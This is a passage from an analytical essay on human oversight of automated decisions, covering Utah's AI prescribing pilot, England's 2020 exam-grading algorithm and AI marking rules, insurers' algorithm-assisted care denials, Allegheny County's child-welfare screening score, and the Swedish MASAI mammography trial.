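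The company responds that it carries malpractice insurance for the AI. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that the policy is the first of its kind. EMARKETER, citing Politico, said the insurance holds the AI to the same accountability standard as a human doctor. Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), which supports the state's approach, argues that requiring insurance closes "the accountability loop".

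Doctronic told the public that it had malpractice insurance, but an insurer pays only when the company is liable, and Doctronic's terms of service made that unlikely. According to the May memo, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that a doctor-patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who paid only for $4 renewals would need more than 50 in six months to raise the cap above $200.

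The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Its later slides mention changes to the terms "to clarify liability". An article by Jaiswal and colleagues, published on August 31, still described terms that denied a physician-patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, though they may have written it before the changes. Better terms would not settle whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Courts have not decided that question, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace.

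These obstacles to compensation can be removed. If the terms allowed the claim and a court treated the company like a prescriber, the woman could recover as much from Doctronic's insurer as she could from a doctor's insurer.

Insurance is less help in getting an explanation. An insurer investigates a claim to decide whether to pay or contest it, and doesn't owe the patient an account of what happened. The agreement is more useful because it requires the company to log every decision point and keep the log available for review. The woman could learn more from the log than from a doctor who approved a refill in a few seconds three months ago and may remember nothing about it. But the agreement doesn't give her a right to see the log. It also frees the company from the state duty to provide her medical record, although federal privacy law may still entitle her to one. The log also covers only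 what the AI did, so to learn why the company offered levothyroxine without requiring blood test results, she would need an answer from the people who made that choice.

Doctronic is insured, but doctors have malpractice insurance too. A doctor personally risks mainly her licence and her reputation. Doctronic has something comparable to lose, because the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. An insurer can also raise the company's premium or demand better safeguards.

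But those penalties depend mostly on the company's overall record. One bad renewal among thousands would hardly change the premium and would be unlikely to make the state close the program. A licensing board, by contrast, can investigate a single complaint about one doctor. Doctronic must tell patients how to complain to the AI office, but that office also negotiated the waivers and runs the pilot.

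A company and its insurer could therefore compensate patients in a clinician's place, and a willing regulator could impose serious consequences on them for a poor record. They are a weaker substitute when a patient wants someone to answer for her own case. Utah could partly address this without having a physician review every renewal. For example, it could require a named medical director to approve the AI's rules, explain serious errors to the patients affected, and risk her licence if she was careless. This wouldn't satisfy Parsons and Rodman, because the director would reason about rules rather than about each patient. It would still be better than a named prescriber whom the division has agreed not to discipline.

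One of Utah's long-term ideas is to license the AI itself, after federal evaluation and a monitored "digital residency". *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), an essay by Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, calls the state's approach a flawed playbook. Bressman told Perrone that Utah had already in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He isn't opposed to AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. A licence would be a good test of competence, but if the state revoked it, only the company could be penalised, because the software has nothing to lose.

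Patients' views of the arrangement are still hard to judge. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". But a physician was approving every renewal at the time, so those patients had the AI's convenience without giving up a doctor's review. From phase two, the agreement requires the company to measure how often patients ask for a physician. Requests becoming rare as the AI's track record grew would support the transitional hypothesis, while a steady rate would support the stable one. The measure would miss people who never used the service because they wanted a doctor.

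## England's 2020 exam grades and machine marking since

Patients in Utah chose to use Doctronic and could ask for a physician at any point. English school leavers had no such choice in 2020, when the government cancelled their exams because of the coronavirus pandemic and the exam regulator, Ofqual, had their grades calculated by formula. Universities offer places to 18-year-olds on condition that they get particular grades in their A-levels, the final school exams, so a pupil can lose her place because of one lower grade.

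### How the formula set a grade

For each subject, Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. The grades were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have raised the share of A-levels at the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting every teacher's grade would have been unfair to pupils with strict teachers.

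Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but, except in small classes, replaced the grades. For each school and subject, the formula started with the share of past pupils who had reached each grade, over three years in the case of most A-levels. It then adjusted that share if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors:

predicted share = past share + match rate × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

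The expected shares came from a national table of how pupils with similar earlier results had done in the subject. The match rate was the proportion of pupils with earlier results on record, either in 2020 or in past years, whichever was lower. Exam boards then gave out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In Ofqual's example, a class of 35 was allotted three A*s and one U, the fail grade. The top three pupils got the A*s, and the pupil ranked last failed, whatever grade the teacher had predicted.

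Suppose Maya is the strongest of 20 pupils taking a subject at a school where none of the last 60 got an A or A*. Her teacher predicts an A, and her results at 16 put her in the second-highest tenth of pupils nationally. For simplicity, assume that all her classmates and predecessors were in the sixth tenth and that the records are complete. In Ofqual's example table, 44.8% of pupils in the second tenth got an A or better, compared with 3.8% in the sixth. Having Maya in the class instead of another pupil from the sixth tenth therefore raises the expected number of these grades by 0.41. The school's past results add none, and 0.41 rounds down to zero, so the best grade Maya can get is a B.

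The last step shifted the grade boundaries to keep each subject's national results on target. Maya was close to the boundary, so this could have lifted her back to an A, but it wasn't based on her work either.

The school's poor record may have been partly bad luck. If each of the 60 past pupils had a 3.8% chance of an A, there was about a 10% chance that none would get one. The formula treated a run like this as a lasting feature of the school.

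Maya would probably have kept her A if her class had been very small. Past results are a poor guide to how a handful of pupils will do, so the formula gave more weight to teachers' grades when a kind of average of current and past entries was below 15. In the smallest classes it used the teachers' grades alone.

The 2020 grading model was statistical, not AI in the modern sense. It followed fixed rules, and anyone with the data could have checked a grade on a spreadsheet. Ofqual (2024) made the same distinction, describing AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous". The case still shows how people reacted to a mechanical decision whose method was public.

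### How accurate the formula was

Ofqual tested the formula by using it to predict 2019 grades. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. This standard is lenient, since giving every past pupil in Ofqual's example school a C would have met it for 70% of them. The test also assumed that teachers' rankings were correct, though a teacher may find it hard to say which of two average pupils would have done better.

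Ofqual also pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But a formula that lowered every teacher's grade by one would have scored 100% on that measure.

A stronger defence is that ordinary exam marking is unreliable too. Ofqual found that the formula's chance of giving exactly the right grade was in a similar range to an examiner's chance of matching the grade a senior examiner would have given. In its 2018 study of marking, the examiner's chance ranged from about 96% in maths to about 52% in combined English language and literature.

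Even with similar error rates, an examiner's mark is easier to challenge than a 2020 grade, because another examiner can mark the pupil's work again. Maya's B was based largely on the results of people she may never have met, and there was no exam paper to re-mark.

### The protests and the reversal

Results came out on August 13, 2020. The formula had lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades in England, and pupils protested against the algorithm with chants and placards outside the Department for Education in London. England switched to teachers' grades on August 17, according to the withdrawal notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Pupils kept their calculated grade if it was higher than their teacher's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

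The protesters had at least three grounds for complaint. One was that the formula misjudged individual pupils. Some patients fear that an AI will treat them as an average case, a worry known as uniqueness neglect, and the formula did treat pupils this way. A more accurate formula would have made fewer such errors, but Maya might still have objected to a grade that depended on her school's past results.

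Another complaint was that the formula treated schools unfairly. The share of A-levels at A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, more than twice the rise at comprehensives, partly because small classes are more common in private schools. However, Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the formula had changed teachers' grades by similar amounts across social groups. The adjustments were larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, and for worse-off pupils at lower grades.

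Pupils also could not appeal their grades themselves, and their schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data. On August 15 Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. A teacher could explain Maya's place in the ranking but not her grade, and Ofqual, which could explain the formula, knew nothing about her work. She could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for a university course starting that September.

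The reversal raised many grades and lowered none, so pupils had reason to welcome it whoever had made the judgment. The relief that followed is therefore weak evidence that people prefer human judgment even when it is less consistent. A pupil with an unusually strict teacher may have been treated as unfairly as Maya, but she had no higher grade to point to. We could only separate dislike of the formula from dislike of low grades with a case where the formula was generous and the teachers were harsh.

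After schools used teachers' grades again in 2021, a survey for Ofqual found that public understanding of the exams had dropped sharply and that confidence in how the system dealt with malpractice had fallen, Whittaker reports in *Understanding of exams plummets after switch to teacher grades*. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper from January 2026, Williamson argues that both algorithms and teacher assessment can provoke strong reactions by changing what pupils had been led to expect. On this view, part of the anger in 2020 was about losing exams in which pupils' own work decided their grades.

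Officials did answer for the grades. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned within two weeks of the results, and the government removed the education department's most senior civil servant. Pupils got redress faster than most malpractice claimants do, but it came through one political decision for everybody, and nobody had to consider whether any particular pupil deserved an A.

### The rules on AI examiners

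Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a pupil's work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual's 2024 policy explained that the rules require human judgment and that AI marking might be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain.

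Ofqual has kept this position. In January, its *Using AI in marking* (2026) said that AI was "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, though promising for checking examiners' work and training new ones. Ofqual updated its policy in July, and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice on the website of an association for teachers of deaf children, says the regulatory approach "remains the same". The tone has changed a little, since Ofqual's revised summary now also mentions productivity and economic growth.

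Better AI would reduce worries about accuracy, but it would not by itself satisfy a rule that the assessor must be a person. Williamson bases that rule partly on pupils' "legitimate expectations" that trained experts will judge their work. These expectations come from promises and established practice, so they could change if the practice did. The objection to AI examiners is therefore less permanent than it would be if it rested on the nature of machines.

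Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's current chief regulator, told MPs in January that pupils should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had marked the paper first (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). Pupils can currently request a second human review.

Some philosophers reply that this holds AI to a double standard, because nobody can directly observe an examiner's reasoning either. Williamson describes the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's answer, which is that we shouldn't compare an AI with a lone human. Examiners work within a system of training, shared mark schemes and monitoring designed to catch their errors and biases. This is a good answer to the claim that human marking is just as opaque, but exam boards could build similar checks around AI. An AI can also immediately give reasons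 for a mark, although Williamson cites research showing that those reasons may not reflect how the model reached it.

A second examiner can review an AI's mark by marking the paper again, without having to explain the AI's reasoning. Finding that examiner may be the harder problem. Williamson warns that if AI replaced most examiners, fewer teachers would gain experience of marking, leaving fewer people able to judge whether the AI was right.

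Exam boards would also have to decide how much human checking is enough. Williamson describes an arrangement in which humans mark some or all of the papers a second time, and another in which experts only monitor the statistics. Monitoring alone would repeat a weakness of 2020, when officials watched the national totals closely but did not look at individual pupils' work.

Other places allow more machine marking. The EU permits AI to assess students but classes such systems as high-risk. Texas began using a computer to score most written answers in its state tests in the 2023–24 school year, with humans rescoring about a quarter of them. A family there can pay $50 for a rescore, refunded if the score goes up, so appealing is easier for parents who can spare the money. In Massachusetts, an AI system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the 2025 state tests. The problem was discovered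 after a teacher in Lowell read her pupils' essays and saw that the scores didn't fit. Experts who monitored only average scores could easily have missed an error of that size.

### Agreement between AI and human markers

Measures of agreement can make an AI marker look better than it is. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) compared AI marks with those of teaching staff in small computing classes. On one test, taken by 17 students, the correlation was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, yet the AI's marks differed from the staff's by an average of 11.2 out of 121. Correlation mostly reflects whether two markers rank students in the same order, with similar gaps between them, so a marker who is consistently too harsh can still correlate almost perfectly with an accurate one. In 2020, too, a correct ranking did not guarantee a correct grade. On another test, taken by 23 students, the correlation was again 0.97,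 but the average difference was only 4.3 marks out of 100. On two further tests, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the model.

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a larger project in which AI marks agreed with checked benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of answers. Humans marked the answers on which the AI had low confidence. The association promotes technology in assessment, and it doesn't say how close two marks had to be to count as agreeing. Sending low-confidence answers to humans also works only if the AI's confidence is usually low when its marks are wrong, and Williamson notes that a model's stated confidence often doesn't match its accuracy.

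Agreement also doesn't show that an AI rewards the right things. Williamson cites research in which an older type of language model gave credit to nonsense essays written in complex language. Current models are much more capable and probably make this mistake less often. But England's exam boards set new questions every year and rarely try them out on pupils first, so good results on last year's paper are only indirect evidence about this year's. One recommended safeguard is to have humans mark a sample of answers to each new exam, which would use some of the time and money that AI saves.

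### Whether people accept AI marks

In a June 2025 YouGov poll reported by The Independent, 62% of British adults opposed teachers using AI to mark coursework and 27% supported it. Most supported teachers using AI for administrative tasks such as lesson planning. Opposition to AI marking was higher among women (67%) than men (57%), according to Schools Week. In an older survey for Ofqual, reported by Tes, 26% of respondents were happy for AI to mark exams. The surveys' questions and samples differ too much to establish a trend, but the results show no sign that support has grown much.

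Doubts about AI's accuracy are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many people doubt human marking as well. Ofqual's *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* (2026) surveyed pupils, parents, teachers, employers and others in late 2025 about GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. While 79% agreed that GCSEs are a trusted qualification, only 46% agreed that the marking is accurate, so at least 33% must have agreed with the first statement but not the second. Only about half thought the reviews and appeals process was fair, so confidence in appeals can't fully account for the trust in GCSEs either.

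Students who have received AI marks seem less hostile. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, students rated four AI-assisted assessments between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5 on average for qualities such as fairness and clarity. They mildly preferred AI-assisted marking to manual marking, and none of the 24 asked for a regrade, although some wanted the right to opt out. In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) had 27 students compare AI feedback on a programming project with the original human feedback. These students worried that the AI didn't understand the context of their work or respond to them personally. Both studies used small groups of computing students, who may be unusually comfortable with software, so they are a poor guide to how parents would react to an AI-marked English exam.

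Appeals were much more common in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), where students submitted 185 appeals on about 850 papers that AI had helped to mark, or roughly one for every five papers. Students who answered a survey reported varying satisfaction with how the appeals went. An appeal that might raise a mark is worth making whoever marked the paper, so the number of appeals doesn't show that students distrusted the AI.

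None of these studies gave some students a right of appeal to a human and withheld it from others, so they can't show whether that right makes AI marks more acceptable. The right might reassure even students who never use it, since people in Dietvorst's experiments were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. A direct test would give students identical AI marks and offer some a human review, some a review by a second AI and some no review. If students only wanted errors corrected, an equally accurate AI reviewer should satisfy them as well as a human would.

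The stakes probably matter as well, but the evidence is indirect because students in these experiments usually had little to lose. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), for example, 155 students did a short exercise for a small amount of extra credit. Williamson expects AI marks to become more acceptable for practice work. She quotes a classroom writing tool's message to students, "If you think it got it wrong, that’s fine". That is sensible advice for feedback on a draft, because the student can ignore a bad comment and her teacher can correct it, but it would not be acceptable for an A-level grade.

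English exam boards are looking at AI as a check on human examiners in exams that decide a pupil's future. Tes' *Exams* reported that AQA, one of the largest boards, planned to compare AI marks with examiners' marks on real GCSE and A-level data. An examiner still decides the mark and can answer for it, while the AI flags marks that look wrong. The AI would in effect become the examiner if examiners changed every flagged mark automatically, but if they look at the work again each time, pupils could get more accurate marks and still have a human examiner.

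## Human review of care denials and child-welfare reports

English exam boards are considering AI that checks a human examiner's marks. In two American settings, software scores the case first and a person then makes the formal decision. Health insurers have used such software to manage how long elderly patients stay in nursing facilities, and a county in Pennsylvania has used it to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. The insurers and the county say that a human decides, but the people deciding have had very different chances of changing the result.

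### How nH Predict estimates a nursing stay

In spring 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the public insurance for older Americans. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. (Potter is a former Cigna executive and a well-known critic of health insurers.) Lokken's estate and seven other plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict replaced medical professionals in decisions to end or refuse care.

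NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed nH Predict. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimates how long the patient will stay and when she should leave. UnitedHealth says the tool also estimates how much function she will regain and how much help she will need at home.

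Such an estimate can help with planning, for example in arranging a home carer before the patient leaves, but it is much less suitable as a limit on cover. Suppose the estimate is 17 days because half of similar patients went home before then and half later. If an insurer stopped paying for everyone at 17 days, about half would lose cover before they would otherwise have gone home.

In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that only medical directors, who are physicians, can refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says its care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, use nH Predict to help choose a date for reviewing a patient's case. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the nursing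 facility and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director.

Even if the company's account is accurate, the algorithm could affect who is denied care. If nH Predict leads a coordinator to review one patient on day 17 and another with the same needs on day 30, the first could lose coverage almost two weeks earlier. Even if a physician never looks at the estimate and judges every file fairly, she may see only the files that coordinators send her, on dates the estimate helped to set.

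The company has about 122 medical directors and nearly 2,000 coordinators, or 16 coordinators for each physician. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a physician working eight hours would have half an hour for each case. If they referred five cases each, she would have six minutes. UnitedHealth's memorandum doesn't give the number of referrals, so either estimate could be closer to the truth.

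### Pressure to follow the estimate

The most serious allegation about human review is that naviHealth employees risked losing their jobs if they didn't closely follow the algorithm's projections of how long patients would stay. *Denied by AI*, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, reported this and also that the company set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days. The lawsuit repeats both claims.

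A 1% margin leaves very little room for judgment. If a coordinator has 100 patients with projected stays of 17 days each, the target allows 17 days beyond the projected total of 1,700. Letting one patient stay twice as long as projected would use all 17, and any other extension would have to be offset by someone leaving early.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations about the target and about discipline. Its main defence, that only physicians refuse coverage, doesn't answer them, because the alleged pressure could have fallen on the coordinators. A coordinator who can't deny care but must meet a target for length of stay has a reason to refer patients to a physician who can. Physicians could therefore have made every denial even if the algorithm strongly influenced which patients were denied.

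### What the court will decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

The case is therefore about who made the decision, and the court will not rule on whether Lokken medically needed to stay longer. The plaintiffs could win by showing that the wrong kind of decision-maker made the decision, without having to show that it was careless, as most malpractice plaintiffs must.

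The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could settle the dispute about pressure. They include performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records since November 2017 for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, as well as documents about whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. The order expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

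Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. The court may postpone those dates, because at a September 1 hearing it extended one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). No court has found that UnitedHealth let an algorithm decide, or that it broke its contracts.

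### The "90% error rate" and the rise in denials

The best-known claim in the lawsuit is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which UnitedHealth also denies. Even if that figure is correct, it is not the error rate for all denials, because patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

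Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 1,000 refusals, that would mean 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. Because nobody tested the other 880, the error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from about 10%, if those 880 were all correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

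The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. If a physician reviewed every denial, as UnitedHealth says, a high reversal rate would count against the physicians as well as the algorithm.

Better evidence comes from the insurers' own records. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests to authorise post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. During this period, the company was automating parts of the process. In early 2021 it tested a model that sped up reviews and increased denials. An internal committee attributed the increase to the model "finding contraindicated evidence missed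 in the original review".

That explanation could be right, since software may well find a disqualifying fact that a tired reviewer missed. The subcommittee did not establish that algorithms caused the rise, and called the figures troubling whether software or human discretion caused them. The figures also cover requests made before care began, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying during his stay. UnitedHealth says its coordinators have not used nH Predict for advance requests since May 2023.

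Denials rose at Humana, another insurer that has used naviHealth, despite a requirement for human review. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, summarises findings by the federal health department's inspector general. Humana refused 6.3% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2022 and 13.5% by June 2024. The two senators wrote that almost all of the later refusals were overturned on appeal, although the insurers had insisted that a human made every final denial. If that is right, the first human review missed most of the problems that a second one caught, and patients waited for care in the meantime.

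### Cigna's denials in batches

The clearest reported example of ceremonial oversight involves simpler software. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checked whether the code for a test or treatment and the code for the patient's diagnosis were on Cigna's list of accepted pairs. If they weren't, the system set the claim aside for denial, and a doctor signed off on such claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

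Internal documents the reporters obtained showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it covered mostly low-cost tests and procedures, and that patients had already received the care, so nobody went without treatment because of it. Patients could still receive a bill. Patients are suing the company in California and, as Potter describes their complaint, allege that doctors denied claims at about one a second. The timings come from journalists' reading of company records, not a court's findings.

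Some of these claims may have been correctly denied. If a plan never covers a test for a particular condition, reading the patient's file might not change the decision, and Cigna could have applied the rule openly without a doctor. But the doctor's signature implied that someone had considered whether this patient was an exception, which is impossible in 1.2 seconds. The doctor was named as responsible for the denial but had made no judgment that he or she could later explain.

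### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may make those decisions. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may not use a tool that relies solely on data about groups of patients. They must also review their tools' performance periodically and let regulators inspect the tools.

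Several other states passed similar laws in 2025. Texas barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. Maryland and Nebraska restricted insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

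California had already for years allowed only qualified clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and federal rules already required Medicare Advantage insurers to have a physician or other suitable professional review such refusals. UnitedHealth says in its defence that it did this. The state laws would also have done little for Lokken, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage. The more relevant change came in 2024, when the federal Medicare agency told insurers that they could not end a patient's care based only on a predicted length of stay.

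Neither California's SB 1120 nor Arizona's law sets a minimum time for a review or bans targets that tie a reviewer's pay or job to the algorithm's estimates. Suppose a Californian insurer used to have a doctor approve 50 algorithmic denials in ten seconds, and now has her open each file for 20 seconds before clicking. If the insurer still expects her to finish 1,000 cases a day, she will probably deny nearly the same patients as before. In Xiao's model of online consultations, doctors likewise confirmed the AI's answer when an independent diagnosis took more effort than it was worth to them.

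The laws could still make a difference. They rule out fully automatic denials, the cheapest option, and a regulator with logs showing 20-second reviews could argue that nobody can consider a medical history in that time. They also give patients a requirement they can enforce. UnitedHealth faces a trial over nH Predict only because it had promised in writing that clinicians would decide, and a statute places a similar obligation on every insurer it covers. The main benefit may therefore be that patients can challenge a denial afterwards, and decisions may improve only if regulators check how the reviews are done.

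### Allegheny County's screening score

In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on calls to its child-protection hotline. The tool searches records of earlier child-welfare reports, jail stays, public mental-health treatment and other contacts with the authorities, and produces a score from 1 to 20. A call screener talks to the person reporting a concern, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

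The first version estimated the probability that the county would remove the child from home within two years if it investigated, and the probability that someone would report the child again if it didn't. For the highest scores, an investigation was the default, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip one.

It is unclear how to judge the score's accuracy, as with many measures outside medicine. Removing a child is the county's own decision, not a direct measure of harm. If officials had removed children from some families too readily in the past, the tool would learn to rate similar families as high-risk. Research by the tool's developers and others found, somewhat reassuringly, that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries.

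Before the county adopted the tool, screeners' decisions often did not match its scores either. The New York Times Magazine reported in 2018 that the county had investigated 48% of the families who would have received the lowest scores and had not investigated 27% of those who would have received the highest.

### What screeners did with wrong scores

For part of the tool's early use, a technical fault made it calculate some of its inputs wrongly. Screeners saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low, without knowing which. This created a test that no county would have run on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

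Screeners changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias, and it is good evidence of meaningful oversight.

A screener might see a score of 18 for a family whose score should have been 8. If she has just heard a neighbour complain about an untidy garden, and the county's records show no earlier reports, she has good reason to doubt the score even if she knows nothing about the software. She would be much less likely to notice an error in information she couldn't see elsewhere.

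The study has limits. The fault did not occur at random, so calls with wrong scores may have differed from other calls in ways that also affected the screeners' decisions. The corrected score was itself a prediction, so a screener who agreed with it was not necessarily right about the child. The finding that screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores does not mean they caught every error.

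### Discretion and racial disparities

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied whether screeners' freedom to disagree with the score was fair to Black families. If the county had followed the score alone, it would have investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was about 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm missed.

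The smaller gap shows that human discretion can reduce a disparity, which many supporters of algorithms had not expected. It doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because some of the children whom screeners chose not to investigate may have needed help.

Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan instead compared the county before and after the tool's introduction, and found that the gap between Black and white children in removals from home had narrowed. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool. The two findings are compatible, because screeners with the tool may have treated families more equally than either screeners alone or the score alone would have.

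These findings come from the tool's early years and may not apply to later versions, because the county has since rebuilt the model. In 2022 Oregon decided to stop using a tool inspired by Allegheny's, shortly after the Associated Press reported on the racial disparities. In early 2023 the AP reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against disabled parents. The county was still using the tool then and defended it as a support for screeners' judgment.

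### Why review worked better in Allegheny

The screeners had information from the caller that the algorithm lacked, because no county database records a neighbour's tone or a teacher's detailed description of a bruise. The screeners could also check much of the family's history themselves. Cigna's doctors reportedly opened no files, so they could not have noticed an error, however skilled they were. UnitedHealth's medical directors do read clinical records, according to the company, but a coordinator collects those records and chooses when to send them.

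Screeners also had time to use what they knew, since talking to the caller was part of the job. An insurer can usually save money by shortening a review, and it gains financially from a denial, at least until the patient appeals. Allegheny's managers, by contrast, had reasons to worry about errors in both directions, because wrongly closing a case may leave a child in danger and wrongly opening one means the county has to pay for an investigation.

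Reviewers' freedom to disagree in practice seems to have mattered more than the formal rules. Screeners in Allegheny still departed from the highest scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Coordinators at naviHealth formally had full authority to extend a patient's stay, but if the allegations are true, they could have lost their jobs for using it too often, which would be a far stronger deterrent than having to ask a supervisor.

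Allegheny's screeners faced some pressure. In interviews with Anna Kawakami, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), they said the organisation's expectations affected how they used the tool and that they knew little about how it worked. But the published studies do not describe anyone losing a job for overriding a score.

The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most, because each would push the outcome in the same direction and the two kinds of decision have little else in common. It also compares a peer-reviewed study of actual errors with allegations that a company denies. The personnel records that UnitedHealth must now produce could help test those allegations. If coordinators received worse evaluations or lost their jobs because their patients often stayed longer than projected, regardless of the patients' condition, the physician's final signature would be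 much weaker evidence of human judgment.

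## Doctors checking AI in breast screening and diagnosis

Researchers in Sweden redesigned radiologists' work around AI, a bigger change than Allegheny County made when it gave its screeners a score. They tested the new arrangement in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden, because a second reader catches some cancers that the first one misses. The trial used AI to decide which scans still needed both.

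### How the trial divided the work

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading from April 2021 to December 2022. In the AI-supported group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

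The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were instructed to read the scan before switching the marks on. If a scan was in the riskiest 1%, they were to recall the woman for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm.

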